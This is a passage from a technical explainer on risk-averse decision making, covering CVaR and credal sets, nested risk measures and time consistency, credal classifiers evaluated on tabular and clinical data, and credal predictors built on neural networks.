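Suppose the posterior gives probability pᵢ to hypothesis i, under which a policy returns Xᵢ. CVaR over the worst fraction q is the smallest value of Σ wᵢXᵢ over all weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ pᵢ/q. For the worst 5%, 1/q is 20, so each hypothesis gets a weight between zero and twenty times its posterior probability.

The least favourable weighting puts as much weight on the worst hypothesis as the cap allows, then on the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The weights reach 1 when the hypotheses used have a total posterior probability of q (the last may count only in part), so the weighted sum is the average over the worst fraction q. In the earlier example, the route over the tile returned −10, −2, 3, 4 and 5 under five equally probable samples. For the worst 40%, the cap is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so −10 and −2 each get a weight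 of 0.5 and the weighted sum is −6, as before.

The definition of CVaR as a maximum over σ shows that no permitted weights do worse. Write (x)₊ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Since Xᵢ ≥ σ − (σ − Xᵢ)₊ for any σ,

Σ wᵢXᵢ ≥ σ − Σ wᵢ(σ − Xᵢ)₊ ≥ σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ(σ − Xᵢ)₊.

The largest value of the right-hand side over all σ is CVaR, so all permitted weights give at least CVaR, and the weights described above give exactly CVaR.

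*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) gives this dual form for losses, where the tail average becomes an upper expectation. CVaR is a "coherent" risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four axioms, one of which is that the risk of two gambles together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Each coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of reweightings. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) calls this set the measure's risk envelope.

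The CVaR set also has a history in horse racing. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) describes the pari-mutuel model, in which a bookmaker starts from a fair probability P₀(A) and sells a bet on A at the higher price min{(1 + δ)P₀(A), 1}. Treated as upper probabilities, these prices define the CVaR set with 1 + δ = 1/q, so averaging the worst 5% corresponds to a markup of 1,900%.

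The weighted objective, λ times the mean plus (1 − λ) times CVaR, is also a lower expectation. Its weights have the form λpᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, so each hypothesis gets between λ and λ + (1 − λ)/q times its posterior probability. Conversely, any weights within these limits that add up to 1 can be written in this form. With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.05 (the worst 5%), the limits are 0.5 and 10.5 times the posterior probability. The set of allowed weights lies inside the CVaR set and shrinks to the posterior alone at λ = 1.

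The cap also determines how much a single strange sample matters. One sample out of 2,000 has a probability of 0.05%, which the worst-5% objective can raise to 1%. If a policy returns −10,000 under that sample and ordinary amounts under the rest, the sample lowers the mean by about 5 and CVaR by about 100, but hardly changes value at risk. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that an arbitrarily small contamination of the distribution can move CVaR by any amount. Bounding the rewards prevents unlimited shifts. Using value at risk would also help, but Brown and colleagues point out that optimising a policy for it is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain, whereas CVaR can be optimised with a linear program.

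### A choice between a shortcut and a detour

Suppose a shortcut returns 10 under 90% of the reward samples and −30 under the other 10%, while a detour always returns 5. The shortcut has a mean return of 6 and averages −30 over the worst 10% of samples. Its weighted objective is therefore 6λ − 30(1 − λ), which is above the detour's 5 only if λ is above 35/36, or about 0.972. If the tail is the worst 20%, half of its samples return 10, so the average is −10 and the shortcut scores higher only if λ is above 15/16, or 0.9375.

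The credal set explains why these weights are so close to 1. If the bad case has probability b, the shortcut is worth 10 − 40b, which is above 5 only when b is below 12.5%. The robot takes the shortcut only if the largest b in its set is below this threshold. The posterior already puts b at 10%, so the largest b must be less than 2.5 percentage points above the posterior's value.

| Tail | Shortcut's CVaR | Largest b with no weight on the mean | Weight on the mean at which the choice flips |
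| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 10% | −30 | 100% | 0.972 |
| Worst 20% | −10 | 50% | 0.9375 |
| Worst 50% | 2 | 20% | 0.75 |
| Worst 80% | 5 | 12.5% | 0 |

With λ = 0.95, which a designer might expect to make the robot nearly risk-neutral, the robot still takes the detour when the tail is the worst 10%, giving up 1 unit of expected return. It takes the shortcut when the tail is the worst 20%. The value of λ is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the robot is unless the designer also states the tail fraction.

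### Rebuilding the set after each observation

When new data arrive, the tail-optimising robot applies Bayes' rule to its posterior and then applies the cap again. It could instead treat its first credal set as a set of priors and update every member without reapplying the cap. The two procedures start from the same set but can lead to very different behaviour.

With pure CVaR over the worst 10%, the cap allows a tenfold increase in probability, so at first the probability that the shortcut is bad ranges from 0 to 1. The robot then watches people use the shortcut, and each sighting is three times as likely if the shortcut is good as if it is bad. After one sighting, the posterior probability that the shortcut is bad is 3.6%, and the largest probability in the rebuilt set is 36%. After two, these figures are 1.2% and 12.2%, and the robot takes the shortcut.

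Under full Bayesian updating of the first set, the robot would take the detour forever, because the set includes a prior that gives the bad case probability 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this failure to learn belief inertia. A rebuilt set also avoids dilation when an observation is irrelevant under the prior, because the posterior, and therefore the set around it, does not change.

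The drawback is that the robot's caution depends on the posterior being roughly right. If the true hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.1%, the worst-5% objective gives it a weight of at most 2%. A designer who overestimates how reliable the demonstrators are can make the true hypothesis's probability that low, and every further demonstration makes the problem worse. Löhr and colleagues raise the same concern about classifiers, because the true distribution may lie outside a set built around a poor estimate. They respond by taking the worst case over a separate credal set of distributions that fit the training data well enough.

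### A plan that reverses

Rebuilding the set can also produce dynamic inconsistency, as fixed sets of priors did in the cleaning example. Suppose four reward hypotheses are equally likely, and a robot will receive a signal showing whether the true one is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Its objective is 0.1 times the mean return plus 0.9 times the average return over the worst half. If the signal is {1, 2}, the robot chooses between option A, which returns 0 under hypothesis 1 and 10 under hypothesis 2, and option B, which returns 4 under both. If the signal is {3, 4}, it gets −20 whatever it does.

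Before the signal, the plan to choose A has returns of 0, 10, −20 and −20. Its mean is −7.5 and its worst half averages −20, so it is worth 0.1 × (−7.5) + 0.9 × (−20) = −18.75. The plan to choose B has a mean of −8 and the same worst half, so it is worth −18.80, and the robot plans to choose A. After the signal {1, 2}, A has a mean of 5 and a worst-half average of 0, so it is worth 0.5. B is now worth 4, so the robot switches to B.

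Before the signal, the least favourable weights are 0.025 each for hypotheses 1 and 2 and 0.475 each for 3 and 4. This puts 0.95 of the weight on the branch where the robot has no choice and leaves hypotheses 1 and 2 with equal weights, which favours A. After the signal rules out that branch, the robot rebuilds the set, and the least favourable weights for A now put 0.95 on hypothesis 1. Full Bayesian updating of the original set would produce the same reversal here, since it also lets the probability of hypothesis 1 range from 0.05 to 0.95.

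A robot that foresaw the switch would give up as much as 0.05 of return to bind itself to A. It could also keep its plan by remembering the threshold σ that marked its original tail. With σ fixed at −20, the objective becomes the expected value of a function of the return, and plans that maximise an expected value stay consistent under Bayes' rule. After {1, 2}, neither A nor B can give a return below −20, so only the mean matters and the robot chooses A. But the robot is then no longer cautious about the difference between 0 and 10, which is the only uncertainty its choice can still affect.

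### Applying the tail average at every stage

Nested risk measures take the opposite approach, applying the tail average again at each stage. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2021), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, treat the posterior as part of the state. Let μ be the current posterior over a parameter θ that describes the unknown parts of the problem, and let r be the next reward. In terms of returns, their recursion is

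V_t(s, μ) = max over a of CVaR over θ ~ μ of E[r + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) | θ],

where s′ is the next state and μ′ is the posterior after the next observation. Working back from the last stage, the robot averages over what could happen next under each θ, then takes the tail average over θ. Each stage's value already includes the choices that the robot will make later, so the plan stays optimal by the measure that it will use then.

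In the four-hypothesis example, A is worth 0.5 under nesting after the signal {1, 2}. Before the signal, the plan to choose A therefore has values of 0.5, 0.5, −20 and −20, which give −18.975. B is still worth −18.80, so the robot prefers B both before and after the signal. Nesting achieves this consistency by enlarging the credal set to a rectangular one. Hypothesis 2 can now get a weight as low as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, although the original objective guaranteed it at least 0.025.

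No later risk measures of the usual kind would reproduce the original tail average exactly. Shapiro and Li cite earlier results that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the mean and the absolute worst case break down into conditional measures of this kind. For almost any policy, provided no other policy is uniformly better, they also construct conditional measures under which it is time consistent. These measures depend on the policy itself, so calling a policy time consistent means little until the designer states which measures will be used to evaluate it later.

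### What nesting costs

Taking tail averages repeatedly can make a robot more pessimistic than taking one once. Suppose a robot is choosing between a detour worth 5 and a shortcut that returns −30 under one of 100 equally likely hypotheses and 10 under the rest. The shortcut's average over the worst 10% of hypotheses is 6, so the robot prefers it. Suppose also that, once the robot is on its way, a signal will reveal which group of ten hypotheses contains the truth. If the signal reveals the group with the −30 hypothesis, that hypothesis alone makes up the worst 10%, so the shortcut's value drops to −30. Before the signal, the worst 10% of hypotheses are the ten in that group, so the nested value of the shortcut is also −30. The robot therefore takes the detour, and would give up as much as 1 unit of value to avoid a signal that it cannot act on.

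Nesting also removes the benefit of hedging. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under the first, each red cell gives a reward of −1 and each white cell gives 0, and under the second these rewards are swapped. A ten-step route with five cells of each colour totals −5 under either hypothesis, so its total is certain. But if the robot learns nothing along the way and averages the worst half at each step, it counts −1 for every cell and values the route at −10. This happens because the unfavourable hypothesis can change from step to step in the nested calculation, although the real reward function stays the same.

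However, nesting does not always add pessimism. Lin and colleagues derive an inequality that puts the nested cost at or above the non-nested one, but the derivation replaces each later tail average with an average over the updated posterior. The result need not hold for an objective that keeps each hypothesis fixed throughout. Suppose a robot faces two pairs of hypotheses, with all four equally likely. Its returns are −30 and 0 under the first pair and −20 under both hypotheses in the second. A single average over the worst three-quarters gives −23.3. If a signal reveals the pair and the robot takes the same tail average at both stages, the result is −20, which is less pessimistic. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) finds that the tightest time-consistent measure that never understates the original risk is a composed CVaR that becomes more conservative over time.

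This makes a nested objective hard to explain to a user. "The average return in the worst 5% of cases" describes a single tail average but not a chain of them. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) lists poor interpretability as a drawback of nested measures in general, and convenient recursions as an advantage.

### Guarantees as data accumulate

The pessimism fades with data. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2025) study a version in which the robot keeps its posterior fixed during an episode and updates it between episodes. The recursion has a unique solution because each pass multiplies any error by at most the discount factor γ. For a fixed policy with known rewards and unknown transitions, they prove that the robot underestimates the policy's value on average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of observed transitions, so four times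 as much data halves the gap. The shortfall at each step is proportional to 0.80 if the robot optimises for the worst half of the posterior and 2.06 if it optimises for the worst 5%, and these shortfalls add up over future steps.

They also bound regret, the total value lost compared with the best policy for the true environment. For general reinforcement learning, the bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero. The proof requires a bonus that encourages exploration, which partly offsets the caution. They need no such bonus for bandit problems, where actions do not affect later states. However, their bound on ordinary regret for these problems contains a factor of about 10¹⁴ when the robot averages the worst 10%. With rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is informative only after more than 10²⁸ rounds.

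Han and colleagues add a second layer of caution, applying one risk measure to chance outcomes and another to the posterior over transition probabilities. Their example is a policymaker who cares about the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. The inner measure averages over the poorest 5% within each possible distribution, and the outer one averages the results over the worst half of the distributions. They prove that their algorithm's values converge to within θ/(1 − γ) of the true optimum, where θ here is the tolerance at which planning stops. For CVaR in both layers, the main term in their bound on how much data is enough grows as the inverse square of each tail fraction. Moving the outer measure from the worst half to the worst 5% therefore multiplies that term by 100, though less data might be enough in practice.

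All three groups focus on uncertain transitions or costs that the robot can learn about by acting. A robot that learns rewards from demonstrations might see no rewards while it works, and then its posterior would not change until a person supplied more data.

These problems also take a lot of computation to solve. In Lin and colleagues' version, the state includes a whole posterior, and the number of functions needed to represent the value exactly grows exponentially with the number of stages. They therefore use an approximation that keeps this number constant. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of these problems to the nested risk calculations.

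Wang and Zhou measured running times on Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice with four holes. Their robot sampled more environments from the posterior for smaller tail fractions. A run took 13 seconds for the worst half, 34 for the worst 10% and 253 for the worst 1%, compared with 10 for Thompson sampling, which plans for a single random draw from the posterior. When the robot had a 10% chance per attempt of climbing out of a hole, the worst 1% gave the lowest regret of the four fractions they tried, narrowly beating the worst 10%. When that chance was 60% or 80%, the worst 20% did best, because falling in did little harm and the robot learned from it how easily it could get out.

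## Credal classifiers on tabular and clinical data

Credal classifiers apply full Bayesian updating to real data. They learn from a table with one row per past case and predict a category, such as a diagnosis, for a new case. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which always returns one category, a credal classifier may return several if different priors in its set make different categories most likely. Researchers have tested these classifiers on dozens of data sets, measuring how often they return more than one category and whether ordinary classifiers do badly on the same cases.

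### From counts to intervals

Many credal classifiers use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Peter Walley proposed in 1996. Suppose that n_k of n past cases belong to class k. A Dirichlet prior acts like a batch of s imaginary cases, with a share t_k of them in class k. Bayes' rule then gives the next case a probability of (n_k + s·t_k)/(n + s) of belonging to that class. Walley's model fixes s, the strength of the prior, and allows every way of sharing out the imaginary cases. The updated probability of class k therefore lies between

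n_k/(n + s) and (n_k + s)/(n + s).

| Past cases | Cases in class k | Interval with s = 1 | Interval with s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.364–0.455 | 0.333–0.500 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.3996–0.4006 | 0.3992–0.4012 |

After n cases, the interval's width is s/(n + s), however many of those cases fall in the class. The interval runs from 0 to 1 before any data and narrows from the first case onwards, because the fixed s limits how much weight any prior can carry. Walley argued for an s between 1 and 2, and Corani and Zaffalon (2008) used s = 1 in the experiments in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*.

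### The naive credal classifier

Naive Bayes is a standard classifier that treats features as independent within each class. To classify a new case, it multiplies each class's share of past cases by the proportion of that class with each of the new case's features, then picks the class with the highest product. The naive credal classifier replaces naive Bayes's single prior with a set of priors. *Statistical inference of the naive credal classifier* (Zaffalon, 2001) gave an exact way to learn it from data, in time proportional to the number of features.

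Suppose a clinic has records of 30 past patients, and a new patient has both poor recall and slow reactions.

| Diagnosis | Patients | With poor recall | With slow reactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alzheimer's disease | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Vascular dementia | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Healthy | 10 | 1 | 2 |

Using the raw proportions, naive Bayes scores Alzheimer's at 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8, vascular dementia at 4.2 and healthy at 0.2. This gives Alzheimer's a probability of 52%, so naive Bayes returns that diagnosis.

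With s = 1, the credal classifier turns each count into an interval. Each diagnosis has a probability of 0.32–0.35 before symptoms are taken into account. The chance of poor recall is 0.73–0.82 with Alzheimer's, 0.55–0.64 with vascular dementia and 0.09–0.18 in healthy people. The classifier can't combine the ends of these intervals freely, because the values it combines must all come from the same prior. It therefore uses the maximality rule, which compares the diagnoses in pairs and drops any that is less probable than another under every prior.

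In this comparison, the least favourable prior for Alzheimer's puts the one imaginary patient in the vascular group with both symptoms. Vascular dementia then scores 11 × 7/11 × 8/11 = 5.1, and Alzheimer's scores 4.8. If the imaginary patient has Alzheimer's instead, Alzheimer's scores 5.7 and vascular dementia scores 4.2, so neither diagnosis dominates the other. "Healthy" scores at most 0.5, so Alzheimer's dominates it. The classifier therefore returns "Alzheimer's or vascular dementia".

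If the clinic had ten times as many patients in the same proportions, one imaginary patient could raise the vascular score to only 42.9, below the 48 for Alzheimer's. The credal classifier would then return Alzheimer's alone, although naive Bayes would still give it a probability of 52%. The credal classifier returns more than one diagnosis when it has too little data, whereas a probability near 50% can also come from a case that is hard to call however much data there is.

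Corani and Zaffalon observed this difference on real data. On a two-class data set with 1,300 training cases, the credal classifier returned a single class for about 40% of the cases where naive Bayes gave its answer a probability of 50–55%. It also returned both classes for some cases where naive Bayes gave its answer a high probability. Across 18 data sets, naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90% in 62% of cases. The credal classifier returned more than one class for 1.5% of these, and naive Bayes was right on 54% of that group, compared with 94% of the rest.

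Zero counts cause needless indecision. If none of the clinic's Alzheimer's patients had slow reactions, some priors would make that combination almost impossible, so Alzheimer's could not dominate any other diagnosis for a new patient with slow reactions. Later versions of the classifier remove the most extreme priors to avoid this.

### Missing values

Medical records often have gaps, and a gap can be informative, for example when the most impaired patients fail to finish a test. Most classifiers ignore missing values. This is reasonable if the values are "missing at random", which roughly means that the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value. Corani and Zaffalon's version of the naive credal classifier lets the user specify which features meet this condition. For the others, it considers every way of filling the gaps, and one diagnosis dominates another only if it is more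 probable under every prior and every completion.

In the larger clinic, suppose recall scores are missing for 20 of the 100 vascular patients, and 48 of the other 80 had poor recall. If the scores are missing at random, the classifier uses the 60% rate among the 80 and still returns only Alzheimer's. If they are not missing at random, all 20 might have had poor recall. Vascular dementia could then score 48.5 against 48 for Alzheimer's, so the classifier returns both.

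This caution can make a classifier much less informative. Corani and Zaffalon deleted 5% of the feature values at random from their 18 data sets. The classifier gave a single answer for 91% of cases when it was set to treat the gaps as random, but for only 33% when it was set to assume nothing about them. Naive Bayes was right on 74% of the cases left undecided in the second setting. The credal classifier's answers to those cases contained the true class 98% of the time, but they listed six classes on average, on data sets that averaged 8.8 classes.

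In a harsher test on a seven-class data set, the share of single-class predictions fell from 55% to 18% when the deletion rate for the affected values rose from 5% to 15%. Using fewer features raised the share to 49%. Unlike uncertainty about the prior, uncertainty about missing values may not shrink as the data set grows, because a larger table usually has more missing values.

### How well the indecision is placed

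Naive Bayes is a simple model, so its errors might have little to do with the prior. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) applied the same approach to a stronger method, averaged one-dependence estimators (AODE). AODE builds one model per feature, in which all the other features may depend on that feature as well as on the class, and averages the models' predictions.

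Their first credal version considers every prior over these models that gives each at least 1%. With 16 features, a model's prior probability can be anywhere from 1% to 85%. The minimum is necessary because the classifier would learn nothing from completely ignorant priors. The classifier first discards any model whose likelihood is below 1/10,000 of the best one's, which is a very lenient form of threshold updating. Otherwise it uses full Bayesian updating, weighting each remaining model by its prior probability and by how well it predicted the training classes.

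The second version replaces the usual posterior weights with "compression" weights, which depend on the logarithm of each model's posterior probability. These weights are more even and hardly change with the prior, so this version almost always returns a single class, even though it uses nearly the same set of priors as the first.

Determinacy is the share of single answers. The table compares it with the accuracy of each method's ordinary counterpart, which uses one prior. The first two rows are from the test with 5% of values deleted at random.

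| Credal classifier | Data sets | Determinacy | Ordinary classifier's accuracy where the credal one gives a single answer | Ordinary classifier's accuracy elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive credal, gaps treated as random | 18 | 91% | 83% | 48% |
| Naive credal, gaps unexplained | 18 | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| AODE, Bayesian weights | 40 | 94% | 83% | 52% |
| AODE, compression weights | 40 | 99% | 82% | 47% |

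The ordinary classifier was unreliable on the cases where the credal classifiers were undecided. Its accuracy on them drops sharply in every row, and for the naive credal classifier it dropped on every data set. The credal classifiers usually gave a useful answer to these cases. When undecided, the AODE version with Bayesian weights returned 2.3 classes on average, and these included the true class 90% of the time. However, the credal classifiers missed most of the errors. With 94% determinacy and 83% accuracy on the decided cases, about 16 of every 100 cases get a single, wrong class, while only six get more than one class.

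The credal versions also take longer to classify a case. Corani and Antonucci estimate that classification time grows with the number of classes and the square of the number of features for ordinary AODE, and with the square of the number of classes and the cube of the number of features for the credal versions.

### The price of an undecided answer

How credal classifiers compare with ordinary ones depends on how much credit an answer with several classes gets. Discounted accuracy gives an answer with k classes a score of 1/k if it includes the true class and 0 otherwise. *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score from a betting game. A bettor who has narrowed the options to k classes but must name one can pick uniformly at random. This wins with probability 1/k whichever of them is the true class, and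 no other strategy guarantees a higher probability.

Zaffalon and colleagues describe two doctors. One always answers "healthy or ill", and the other names one of the two at random. Both have an expected discounted accuracy of 0.5, but most patients would prefer the doctor who admits to not knowing. They explain this preference as risk aversion, since the undecided doctor scores 0.5 every time and the guesser scores 0 or 1. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (2012) describes their measure as having an objective part and a part that depends on the decision-maker's aversion to risk.

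Two versions of the measure have become standard. If x is the discounted accuracy of an answer, they are

u65 = 1.6x − 0.6x² and u80 = 2.2x − 1.2x².

A prediction that includes the true class scores 1 under both u65 and u80 if it names only that class. With two classes it scores 0.65 under u65 and 0.80 under u80, and with three it scores 0.47 and 0.60. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) likewise lets the user set the trade-off between accuracy and precision.

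With two classes, the credal classifier outscores the ordinary one if the credit for an undecided answer is higher than the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the undecided cases. Zaffalon and colleagues tested this on about 3,200 chess endgame positions, training both naive classifiers on small samples. Their figures imply the following gains for the credal classifier, in points per 100 positions.

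| Training positions | Undecided | Naive Bayes accuracy on these | Gain at a price of 0.50 | At 0.60 | At 0.65 | At 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 98% | 59% | −8.8 | +1.0 | +5.9 | +20.6 |
| 20 | 71% | 64% | −9.9 | −2.8 | +0.7 | +11.4 |
| 50 | 40% | 62% | −4.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +7.2 |
| 150 | 15% | 59% | −1.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +3.2 |

Raising the score for an undecided answer from 0.60 to 0.65 reverses the result in the middle rows. Naive Bayes does better throughout under discounted accuracy, because its guesses on the undecided cases are better than chance. The choice of score also matters less as the training set grows and fewer cases are left undecided. On Corani and Antonucci's 40 data sets, the AODE version with Bayesian weights improved on its ordinary counterpart by about 1% under u65 and 2% under u80.

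The case for scoring an undecided answer above a random guess is weaker when someone relies on many predictions at once. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with a trader, who cares about the total from a day's trades. Good and bad guesses partly cancel out over many trades, so the undecided answer's advantage eventually disappears under the two risk-averse utility functions they examined.

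These comparisons also require the ordinary classifier to name one class every time. It could instead return both classes whenever that had the higher expected score, which under u65 means whenever its top probability is below 65%. The 2024 slides *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* describe this kind of set-valued prediction from a single distribution. This approach works only if the probabilities are reliable, and naive Bayes is often overconfident. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) reports that its credal method performed better with reduced data than rules that abstain based on one distribution. The task was to predict several yes-or-no labels per case, so the result may not carry over to a single diagnosis.

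### Dropping the models that fit badly

In *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier*, Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani (2011) tested threshold updating as an alternative to full Bayesian updating. Their classifier starts with every possible setting of the probabilities in a naive Bayes model, drops those whose likelihood falls below the threshold, and applies maximality to the rest.

With more data, the imprecise Dirichlet model's interval narrows faster than the threshold rule's. Suppose a coin lands heads in half of its tosses. After 10 tosses, a threshold of 0.85 keeps chances of heads from 0.41 to 0.59, and the Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives almost the same interval, 0.42–0.58. After 1,000 tosses, the threshold interval is 0.491–0.509 and the Dirichlet interval is 0.499–0.501. The threshold interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because, like a confidence interval, it allows for chance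 variation in the sample. The Dirichlet interval covers only the influence of the prior, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

Antonucci and colleagues also changed how the classifier handles zero counts, by including the new case in the likelihood with its class left blank. In one of their examples, all 50 past cases of class A had the first of two features and none had the second. Each feature appeared only once among the 50 cases of class B. For a new case with both features, the standard naive credal classifier returns both classes, while the threshold classifier returns only A for any threshold of at least 0.22.

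The comparison of the two rules used nine two-class data sets and a threshold of 0.75 chosen by trial and error. It used a version of the naive credal classifier with slightly restricted priors, to avoid the classifier's problem with zero counts.

| Average over nine data sets | Full Bayesian updating | Threshold updating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Determinacy | 96.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of single answers | 84.2% | 85.5% |
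| Naive Bayes accuracy on undecided cases | 53.1% | 57.6% |
| Discounted accuracy | 82.8% | 82.7% |

The threshold classifier was undecided slightly more often, and the extra cases it left undecided were somewhat easier. When the researchers compared settings at which both classifiers were undecided equally often, the other scores were nearly identical. In simulations with 25 training cases, for example, both classifiers gave a single answer in 90.1% of cases, and 90.4% of those answers were correct. The choice of rule therefore had little effect on which cases seemed doubtful. It mainly affected how quickly the classifiers became less undecided with more data. The researchers found no general way to predict which settings would make the two rules match.

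The threshold rule is also easier to extend to other models. *Likelihood-Based Robust Classification with Bayesian Networks*, by Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, applies it to networks in which features can depend on one another in any pattern, which no earlier credal classifier could handle. With a threshold of 0.15, the classifier returned a single class for around 90% or more of instances on most of the seven data sets. On the data sets with more than two classes, when it returned several classes, they included the true class 84% of the time and made up 58% of the possible classes on average. The paper does not compare this classifier with other credal classifiers.

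### Use in diagnosis

Undecided answers suit medicine because a doctor can often order another test. In *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier*, Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2003) combined the classifier with the Cognitive Drug Research system, then the most widely used computerised set of cognitive tests in dementia research. Dementia had no definitive cure, but doctors could sometimes contain it if they caught it while the impairment was mild. The training database was incomplete, so the treatment of missing values mattered. An earlier conference paper on the tool, *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening* (2001), describes its predictive performance as "unmatched", but this is the developers' own assessment. Accurate predictions alone do not show that patients received better care.

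The later benchmarks include two medical data sets, one of which has records of 155 hepatitis patients. The naive credal classifier gave a single answer for 95% of these patients, and naive Bayes was right on 86% of those cases but only 60% of the rest. The rest were only about seven patients, too few to measure accuracy precisely.

For the other data set, which covers heart scans, Corani and Zaffalon trained on 67 patients and tested on 200. The credal classifier returned both classes whenever naive Bayes assigned its predicted class a probability below 75%. Naive Bayes did no better than guessing on those patients. An ordinary classifier that abstained only below 65%, the threshold implied by u65, would have returned a single class for some of them.

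Researchers have continued to develop these methods mainly on benchmark data. The *Credal discrete classifier*, for example, uses belief functions to give a range for the risk of each decision, and it often matched or outperformed ordinary classifiers on several benchmark data sets. Evidence from routine clinical use would have to include the time and money doctors spend resolving undecided answers.

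It would also need a scoring system that accounts for how serious each error is. Discounted accuracy, u65 and u80 treat all errors as equally serious, and Corani and Antonucci describe comparing credal and ordinary classifiers when some errors are worse than others as an open problem. If a patient has Alzheimer's disease, these measures give "Alzheimer's or vascular dementia" the same score as "Alzheimer's or healthy", although the doctor can conclude that the patient is ill only from the first.

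## Credal predictors built on neural networks

The naive credal classifier can update every prior in its set exactly, because each prior only adjusts a table of counts. A large neural network can have millions of weights, so nobody can list every weight setting that fits its training data. Researchers instead represent the set with a few trained networks, or with controlled changes to the output of a single one. The set then depends on both the updating rule and how well these networks represent the others that fit the data.

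A network that classifies images computes a score for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them so they add up to 1, which gives a probability distribution over classes. A credal predictor returns a set of such distributions for each image.

### Updating every prior and likelihood

Credal Bayesian deep learning, which Michele Caprio and others published in 2024, applies full Bayesian updating to neural networks. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior over its weights and uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior. The credal version takes several priors and several likelihoods and computes a posterior for every pair. A different likelihood can just mean a different network design. The method then averages predictions over the weights under each posterior, which gives one distribution over classes per pair. The credal set contains all mixtures of these distributions,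 known as their convex hull.

This method takes a lot of computation, as Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin explain in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025). Exact posteriors over weights are impractical to compute, so the method uses variational inference, which looks for a simpler distribution close to the posterior. Three priors and three likelihoods would need nine such searches, and each prediction would need several forward passes (runs of the network on the image) per posterior.

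The designer controls the width of the set by choosing how much the priors and likelihoods differ. A combination of prior and likelihood stays in the set even if it predicted the training data badly. Suppose model A gave the data a probability 1,000 times lower than model B did. If the designer gave the two equal weight beforehand, Bayes' rule would leave A with about 0.1% of the weight. However, the set also covers a mixture that began with 99.9% on A, which has almost equal weights after updating. Caprio and colleagues prove that such mixtures fill the convex hull of the posteriors, however badly some of the models fit.

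Recent benchmarks use a reduced version of the method that varies only the priors and samples one set of weights from each of up to 20 posteriors. The sampled networks would disagree somewhat even if they all had the same prior, so the benchmark scores below are weak evidence about the original method.

### Separately trained networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training data. It usually predicts the average of the networks' distributions. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives each class. The credal set contains every distribution within these limits.

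Their example has three weather forecasts.

| | Rainy | Sunny | Cloudy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First forecast | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Second forecast | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Third forecast | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Credal interval | 0.1–0.7 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–0.7 |
| Single prediction | 0.325 | 0.2875 | 0.3875 |

The last row is the "intersection probability", which the wrapper uses to predict a single class. Each class's probability lies the same fraction of the way up its interval, here 37.5%, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The intervals also allow distributions that are not mixtures of the forecasts, such as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

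The wrapper has no explicit updating rule and no parameter for the width of the set. Each network is trained to fit the data as well as possible, which resembles maximum-likelihood updating from several starting points.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) varies how each network is trained. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to do well under the worst distribution in a set around the training data. The paper's method, CreDRO, uses the set that corresponds to CVaR, so each network minimises its average loss over a fraction of the examples, those with the highest loss. With five networks and the default settings, the fractions are evenly spaced from 50% to 100%, so for each batch of 128 images the networks train on the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images with the highest loss, respectively. The lowest and highest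 probabilities across the networks then define the credal set, as in the wrapper. The designer chooses the smallest fraction, which represents how different future images might be from the training images.

### Models that fit nearly as well as the best

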